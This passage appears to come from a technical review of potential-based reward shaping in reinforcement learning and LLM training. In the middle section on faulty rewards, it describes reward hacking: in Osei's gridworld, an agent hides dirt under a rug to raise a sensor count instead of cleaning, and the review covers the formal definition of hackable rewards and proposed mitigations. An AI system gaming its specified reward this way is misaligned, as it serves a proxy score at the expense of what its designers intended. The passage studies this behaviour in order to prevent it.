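In Cart Pole, the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart. At γ = 0.99, setting b to 1 lowers the potential by 100. When the pole falls, the potential returns to zero, and the agent receives almost 100 at once. Balancing the pole is still the better policy, because it earns the same shaping total over time, plus the real reward. But the untrained networks estimated future rewards at between −1 and 1, so falling would have looked far better than balancing. This probably explains the poor scores.

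A similar problem appeared in the grid with a reward of −1 per step. The recommended b lowers the potential by about 20, so the agent receives about 20 whenever an episode ends, including at the time limit. In some runs, the agent got stuck returning to a square where it had once run out of time.

A potential that rises gradually can also give good steps a negative shaping reward. If the potential is positive, this happens when the improvement is smaller than φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. For example, if the potential rises evenly from 0 to 1 across the 25-by-25 grid, each step towards the goal adds 1/48. With γ = 0.95, those steps earn positive rewards for the first 40% of the way and negative ones after that. They are still better than steps back, but a learner whose estimates start at zero will lower its estimates for them and try other actions. The researchers therefore used an exponential potential,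 32 raised to the power φ(s), which gives a positive reward for a gain of 1/48 anywhere on the grid.

A few theorems address learning speed, under narrower conditions. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) proves that shaping speeds up a version of Q-learning that adds a bonus for uncertain actions. The proof assumes that the reward per step is at most 1, and that each state's potential is at least its optimal value but no more than the number of steps in an episode. In the experiments, such potentials helped significantly, while values taken from records with hidden influences usually slowed learning. Bahrpeyma also cites a 2003 result by Laud and DeJong that learning time can depend on the size of a critical region instead of the whole task if shaping keeps informative rewards only a few decisions away.

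Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, found that shaping can also interact badly with other parts of a training system. Their agent must avoid forbidden sequences of events, and a small automaton tracks its progress through them. In the game Seaquest, one rule requires the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and its automaton has 31 states. A potential over the automaton's state is a simple internal-state potential, so the theorem should apply to the environment and automaton together. But in the Colour Bomb V2 task, shaping with such a potential converged to a suboptimal policy, while a cycle-based form of shaping converged to an optimal one. A comparison method that penalises violations failed badly with either form.

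One possible cause is the way RECREG handles risky actions. It replaces actions it classifies as too risky with safer ones and sets the value of the rejected actions to zero. Its convergence proof assumes that real rewards are never negative, so an allowed action is never worth less than zero. Potential-based shaping lowers the values of allowed actions by φ(s) but does not change the zeros assigned to rejected actions. If the best allowed action is worth 5 and the potential is 8, its shaped value is −3, and the agent ranks a rejected action above it. Setting the value of rejected actions to −φ(s) would correct this. Slow learning could also explain the result, and only a further experiment could distinguish between the two explanations.

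### A test procedure

Testing can start before any training, with a few scripted episodes. The agent should stand still, go round a loop, walk to the goal, fail, and wait for the time limit. For each episode, the program logs the potentials and the shaping rewards as the learner receives them, after any clipping or normalisation. It then works backwards from the last step, where F_t is the shaping reward at step t and S_N = 0:

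S_t = F_t + γS_{t+1}.

If the final potential is zero, S_t should equal −φ(s_t) at every step, up to rounding error. If the potential carries over between episodes, S_t should equal γᴺ⁻ᵗφ(h_N) − φ(h_t). Checking only the total from the start of the episode is less reliable, because discounting can hide late errors. At γ = 0.99, an error of 1 at step 500 changes the total by less than 0.01 but changes S₅₀₀ by 1.

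The same check can run on a sample of episodes during training. The program should also log the size of the potential, because any bonus can pass the check if its potential can grow without limit. If the potential relies on Theorem 4.3, the logged values should stay within its limits and never fall. A replay buffer needs a separate check of version numbers, because its batches are not complete episodes.

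During training, the designer should plot the real return separately from the shaped return. If the potential is fixed, every episode starts in the same state, and the final potential is zero, the discounted curves should stay exactly φ(s₀) apart. A shaped return that rises while the real return falls is a warning sign of narrow reward hacking. However, many training programs plot undiscounted totals, and the gap between those can change even when nothing is wrong. For example, in a 200-step episode with γ = 0.99 and a potential that stays at 10 until it drops to zero at the end, the undiscounted shaping rewards add up to about −30, although their discounted sum is −10.

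To find out whether shaping helps, the designer needs runs without it. Bahrpeyma recommends three comparisons for a potential that changes during training, with similar effort spent on tuning each version:

- **No shaping** shows whether the shaping reward helps at all.
- **The best fixed potential** shows whether the potential needs to change.
- **The same method with its updates frozen** shows how much of the benefit comes from the changes.

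Bahrpeyma also recommends testing a deliberately misleading signal. A designer could reverse the sign of the potential, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the final potential is still zero. The designer can then measure how much a badly chosen potential slows training, or whether it prevents the agent from learning within the training budget.

All these comparisons need several random seeds, and the designer should look at each run as well as the average. In the grid with a reward of −1 per step, runs with the recommended b either converged very quickly or did not converge at all, so the average was not typical of any run. If a method succeeds in half its runs, the chance that every seed succeeds is one in eight with three seeds and about one in a thousand with ten.

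## When the real reward is itself wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves any mistakes in the real reward, as in the racing game described earlier. A definition from 2022 lets us state exactly what shaping does to a faulty reward.

### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a specified reward with the reward the designer intended. Write J_spec(π) for a policy's expected return under the specified reward and J_int(π) for its expected return under the intended one. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

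J_spec(π) > J_spec(π′) but J_int(π) < J_int(π′).

Switching from π′ to π then raises the agent's score but makes its behaviour worse. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the rewards are unhackable.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the specified reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner values these plans at 1 and 2. The rewards are hackable because they rank the two plans in opposite orders. A specified reward that counts the attic and the bedroom still omits the kitchen, but it never reverses the owner's ranking of any two plans.

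That second reward is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or leaves it alone. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.6, earns 0.6. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and the kitchen every time earns 0.5, though the owner values it at 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives all policies the same return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem and corrects a companion result that, for any finite set of policies, every reward forms an unhackable pair with some non-trivial reward that ranks the policies differently. The correction excludes the special case where the policies' visit counts all lie on one line.

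Neural-network policies are usually stochastic, so almost any imperfect reward is hackable by this definition. The definition is strict, since it counts pairs of policies that training may never reach. Skalse and colleagues chose it because nobody can reliably predict which policies deep reinforcement learning will find.

### Shaping shifts every return equally

As in the earlier proofs, if the boundary term vanishes, shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount:

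J_shaped(π) = J_spec(π) − E[φ(s₀)],

where the average is over starting states. For any two policies, therefore,

J_shaped(π) − J_shaped(π′) = J_spec(π) − J_spec(π′).

The same pairs of policies therefore meet the definition of hackability for the specified reward and the shaped reward, so shaping doesn't change whether the reward is hackable with respect to the designer's intent. For example, if the house-cleaning robot starts at a potential of 3, its shaped return is −2 for cleaning only the attic and −3 for cleaning the other two rooms, so cleaning only the attic, the worse plan, still scores 1 higher.

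The argument works for any set of policies. It also covers internal-state potentials, with φ(h₀) in place of φ(s₀), as long as the boundary term vanishes and the potential does not depend on the policy we are evaluating. Theorem 4.3 does not give this equivalence, because the potentials it allows can shift the returns of different policies by different amounts.

Exact shaping can thus neither introduce nor repair this kind of fault, but it can affect when the fault appears. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the intended return rose with the specified return for a while, then collapsed as the specified return kept rising. If shaping speeds up learning, an agent with a fixed training budget may reach the collapse, whereas without shaping its training would have ended first.

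### Dirt under the rug

Osei (2026) combined potential-based shaping with a deliberately faulty reward in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A cleaning robot moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. It can vacuum up dirt and empty it into the bin, carrying one load at a time, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the robot's reward is the change in that count. The intended reward is the number of loads delivered to the bin. Vacuuming or covering a dirty cell raises the count by 1, but delivering a load doesn't change it.

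Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt and reached a count of 24.0 with no deliveries. The other actually cleaned and reached 23.9 with 3.6 deliveries, so the specified reward barely distinguished the two.

A DQN agent then trained on a single layout, in episodes of 40 steps with γ = 0.95. Random exploration rarely found either way of earning reward, so Osei added shaping with a potential based on the distance to the robot's next objective, relying on the 1999 theorem to ensure that shaping would not be a second source of misbehaviour. The theorem's guarantee requires an exception for the last step of an episode, which the printed potential lacks, but the discounted boundary term could be no larger than about 0.4. After 500 episodes the agent reached a count of 23 with no deliveries, so the shaping had not stopped it from exploiting the sensor.

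For a second agent, Osei added a cost of 1 for every covering and another 1 for ending an episode with undelivered dirt, and subtracted twice this cost from the reward. The final policies compare as follows:

| | Shaped sensor reward | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Deliveries | 0 | 2 |
| Coverings | 2 | 0 |

The penalty can change which behaviour is best because it does not cancel. Covering a cell now yields 1 − 2 = −1. Osei also proves that in every episode

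rise in the sensor count = deliveries + cost,

because each load that disappears from the sensor's view ends up in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot. If a program stopped the cost from exceeding K, the number of deliveries would always be at least the rise in the count minus K. Osei derives this floor but trained only with the fixed penalty, which discourages the exploits without ruling them out.

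The comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. The second agent trained for 800 episodes, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent began to behave more like the first one again. The demonstrations therefore probably explain much of the difference between the two agents.

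The second agent also kept some of the fault. The count starts at 20, so a final count of 23 with two deliveries and no coverings means the robot ended the episode holding a load. Discounting may explain this, because picking up dirt earns 1 at once, while a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 or more steps later is discounted to less than 1 at γ = 0.95. The figures for the first agent are slightly inconsistent, since its count rose by 3 but the check of the identity lists a rise of 2.

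Osei could write the penalty because the exploits were known. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposes a method for designers who can't list the exploits in advance. The method trains a policy on the specified reward, collects preferences between its behaviour and a reference policy's, and learns a correction g(s, a, s′) to add to the reward. When the specified reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the reward for the rejected behaviour instead of raising it for the preferred one. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks with simulated preferences, it matched or beat all the alternatives the researchers tried.

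Like a shaping reward in the 1999 theorem, the correction g depends on the state, the action and the next state. But g is meant to change the optimal policy, so it would fail if it were an exact potential difference, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### Language models and the last potential

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) describes the training of large language models (LLMs) as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response. The reward may come from a model trained on people's preferences, a rule, such as comparison with a known answer, or another language model acting as judge. A preference model or a judge is a proxy for what people want, and shaping added to its score would preserve its errors.

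In this setting the state already contains all the text so far, so a potential over states can depend on the whole of that history. The discount factor is commonly 1, which turns the shaping reward into a plain difference, φ(s′) − φ(s). For a complete response the differences add up to

φ(final text) − φ(prompt).

Discounting does not shrink the first term, however long the response is. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) therefore requires a bounded potential, a matching discount and a terminal potential of zero when it adds shaping rewards to an agent's turns.

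*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) shows how easily the last condition can be overlooked. Its potential is a model's score for the quality of a chain of reasoning, with the prompt's score set to zero. The shaping rewards for a response then add up to the score of the finished response. The paper presents this as a simplification, because the program no longer has to score any intermediate text, and claims that the optimal policy stays the same. But the sum is the boundary term, which should have been zero. Two correct answers with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 were equally good under the correctness reward, and the added term separates them by 0.6. This changes the objective, although the designer may well want to reward good reasoning.

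### Potentials as an interpretation of proof rewards

Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, and its checker can verify each step, called a tactic. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) used the checker to reward individual tactics as well as whole proofs. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the rest score −0.1.

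They combined these scores with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages each response. Kim and Yun added a tactic's own advantage, which is its score minus the group's success rate, at the tactic's first token.

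With 64 attempts per problem, the model STP-Lean solved 56.7% of the MiniF2F test problems before this training, 57.9% after training on whole-proof rewards alone, and 59.2% after training on both. It solved about 19% of the ProofNet test problems in all three cases.

In an appendix, Kim and Yun relate their scores to an ideal potential, the probability that the proof so far can still become valid. This probability rises with each sound tactic and falls to zero at the first error. They call it a "normative model" and say they do not guarantee optimality, since they neither know nor compute the probability.

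Their caution is justified. They observe that with γ = 1, the scores along any one proof can be written as potential differences by working backwards from a final potential of zero. For a successful proof with five tactics, this gives the starting state a potential of −5. For a failed proof of the same theorem, with five tactics and its first error at the third, the same state gets a potential of 2 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.4. No single potential can therefore produce both sets of scores, and their totals, 5 and −0.4, do not cancel when the two attempts are compared.

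Adding up the scores would also favour long successful proofs, since a proof with seven tactics would earn 7 and one with five would earn 5. Kim and Yun tried this, and it solved fewer problems (57.5% on MiniF2F) than their main method, which does not add up the scores. With the main method, average proof length stayed stable during training.

### Rewards that language models write

A language model can also write another agent's reward as code. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that two well-known systems of this kind, Eureka and Text2Reward, produce rewards without the potential-based form, so a mistake in the code can change the optimal policy. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, say the same of their own system. Its generated code does not apply the discount correction and may contain terms such as a penalty for standing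 still. Even a one-time bonus, such as one for picking up a key, can change which route is best.

Wang and colleagues tested such rewards in grid worlds with ten random seeds. One common failure was "reward flooding", in which the agent accumulates shaping reward without completing the task. Another was code based on a wrong interpretation of the environment's variables. In a small task with lava to avoid, the agent succeeded in 64% of episodes without shaping and 38% with a reward from a single request to the language model, although results varied widely between seeds.

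Their remedy is to train briefly, send the model a diagnosis of what went wrong, and ask it for a revision. In a larger version of the DoorKey task, this raised the success rate from 2.3% without shaping to 97.6%. Adding a list of typical mistakes to the prompt gave much of the benefit by itself. When the first request included the same guidance as the revision requests, none of six comparisons showed a significant advantage for revising, after correcting for multiple tests.

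A designer could instead ask the language model for a potential and let the program compute the differences. The model's errors would then leave the optimal policies of the specified task unchanged, though they could still slow learning.

### Potentials from a model that compares images

Müller and Kudenko show how much a potential can achieve when its source is unreliable. In their experiments, a vision-language model judges which of two images is closer to the goal. They compared their program with RL-VLM-F, which learns from the same kind of judgements but uses the learned score directly as a reward. To make the comparison fair, they added the task's own reward to that score.

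The tasks use simulated robot arms. The robot gets a reward of 1 for every step on which the door, switch or other object is in its goal position, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing the first image would be right 49.5% of the time.

| Task | Correct comparisons | Score as potential | Score as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 75.3% | Faster than no shaping | Similar gain |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Faster than no shaping | Interfered with learning |
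| Light switch | 60.4% | Faster than no shaping | Interfered with learning |
| Button | 59.4% | Faster than no shaping | Interfered with learning |
| Window | 54.7% | Faster than no shaping | Similar gain |
| Door, drawer | 48.5%, 47.7% | Slightly better than no shaping | Worse than no shaping |

Each result comes from five runs. With about 70% of comparisons correct, the score was not a safe reward on the top burner task, but it was a useful potential.

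Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate and trained 20 agents on the door task at each rate. Agents learned faster when at least 60% of the answers were correct. Even when every answer was wrong, the agents learned the task and eventually did better than agents without shaping. The researchers suggest that a misleading potential may still make exploration more efficient. If so, some of the benefit in the table may have little to do with the model's judgement.

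The arrangement works because the real reward comes from a direct measurement of the object's position, so the vision-language model's mistakes affect only the potential. If the model's output were the only reward available, its mistakes would be part of the task itself, and no potential could remove them.

### Rewarding progress towards the right answer

Language-model agents that search for information may take many turns before they answer a question, and a reward for the final answer gives little indication of which searches helped. Several methods from 2026 therefore track the probability that a model assigns to the known right answer. Let p_t be this probability after turn t. *A²TGPO* (2026), following an earlier method called IGPO, rewards each turn except the last with the rise p_t − p_{t−1}, and rewards the last turn with the ordinary reward R for the answer. Over T turns with γ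 = 1, the sum is

R + p_{T−1} − p₀.

These are potential differences until the last turn, when the potential should return to zero but does not. The leftover p_{T−1} can change which policy is best. If p₀ is 0.2, a policy that reaches a probability of 0.9 and answers correctly 70% of the time has a total of 1.4, while one that reaches 0.5 and answers correctly 80% of the time has a total of 1.1. Probability and accuracy usually rise together, so such cases may be rare. Subtracting p_{T−1} on the last turn would remove the problem and leave a total of R − p₀.

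#### A potential that changes with the policy

*A²TGPO* computes p from the policy it is training, so the potential changes with every update. *Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes a potential based on predicted output length, warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly when the potential and the policy change together.

With the corrected last turn, the damage would be limited. All responses in a group answer the same question, so if the same version of the policy scores them, they share the same p₀, which cancels when the program compares them. Policies from different stages of training would have different p₀, so their shaped returns would not be comparable. The program also treats p as a fixed number when it calculates the update, so training does not directly push the policy to lower its initial probability.

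*CIGPO* (2026) keeps the potential fixed by computing the probability with a frozen copy of the model. It uses the logarithm of the probability, and its last turn also receives only the ordinary reward, so the boundary term remains.

#### What normalisation does to the sum

Suppose a program uses the corrected last turn and then applies GRPO's normalization separately to each turn, subtracting the mean of the group's values for that turn and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose also that two responses, A and B, earn the same real reward. In A, the probability goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.6 and then to the terminal zero. In B, it goes from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.5 and then to zero.

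| Turn | A, raw | B, raw | A, normalised | B, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1 | 1 |

The raw rewards cancel as they should, but B scores higher after normalisation. Each turn has its own divisor, so a gain on one turn and the matching loss on another no longer have the same weight. *A²TGPO* also groups rewards by turn, so correcting its last turn would not by itself restore the guarantee.

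Using one average and one divisor for all turns in the group would keep the sums equal for responses with the same number of turns. For responses of different lengths, subtracting the average would act as a constant reward or penalty per turn. Adding up each response's rewards before normalising would cancel the shaping exactly, because every total contains the same −p₀, which disappears when the program subtracts the group's average. The agent would then train as it would on the final reward alone.

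#### The guarantee or the hint

Computing a separate return for each turn does not solve this problem. With exact shaping, the rewards from turn t onwards sum to R − p_{t−1}. The agent's choice at turn t cannot affect p_{t−1}, so the shaping provides no information about whether that choice was good. At best it reduces the noise in the updates. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all reinforcement learning for language models uses full returns of this kind to assign credit.

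*IG-Search* (2026), which rewards individual searches for information gain, claims the opposite property, a useful training signal even when every answer in the group is wrong. Exact shaping cannot provide such a signal to a learner that relies on full returns. The signal can come from a boundary term that does not cancel, or from judging each turn by its own gain and ignoring what follows. *CIGPO* does not add up discounted rewards over turns. If a search finds only a name that the agent needs for its next search, a method that judges turns separately may give all the credit to the second search. A learner that estimates values and updates them after every step could in principle get a signal from wrong answers and keep shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy is unchanged, but few language-model systems train this way.

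The reported gains suggest that the hint helps. *IG-Search* answered an average of 43.0% of questions exactly across seven benchmarks, 0.9 percentage points more than the next-best method that rewards single steps. *InfoPO* (2026), which also rewards information gain, did substantially worse on nearly all tasks without the task reward, so the information reward can't replace it. Researchers could measure the effect of the missing guarantee by training the same agent with and without the final subtraction of p_{T−1} and comparing the accuracy of its answers.

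Some methods use potentials without claiming that the shaping theorem applies to them. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials from statistics over groups of attempts and uses their differences directly as advantages, but notes that the classical result assumes fixed potentials. *TreeHCA* (2026) goes back and tries alternatives when the answer's probability falls, and *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) allocates more of its samples to branches where the probability has risen. Choosing where to sample this way changes the data the policy learns from, which the shaping theorems do not address.

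The probability of the right answer is also a proxy for having found good evidence. In *A²TGPO*, it depends on everything in the history, including the agent's own text, so an agent might raise it by writing down a lucky guess. *CIGPO* prevents this by computing the probability from only the question and the retrieved evidence. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes measures based on a model's probabilities as potentially unreliable. It has a separate model answer the question from the evidence collected so far, and rewards each search for the change in that model's score.
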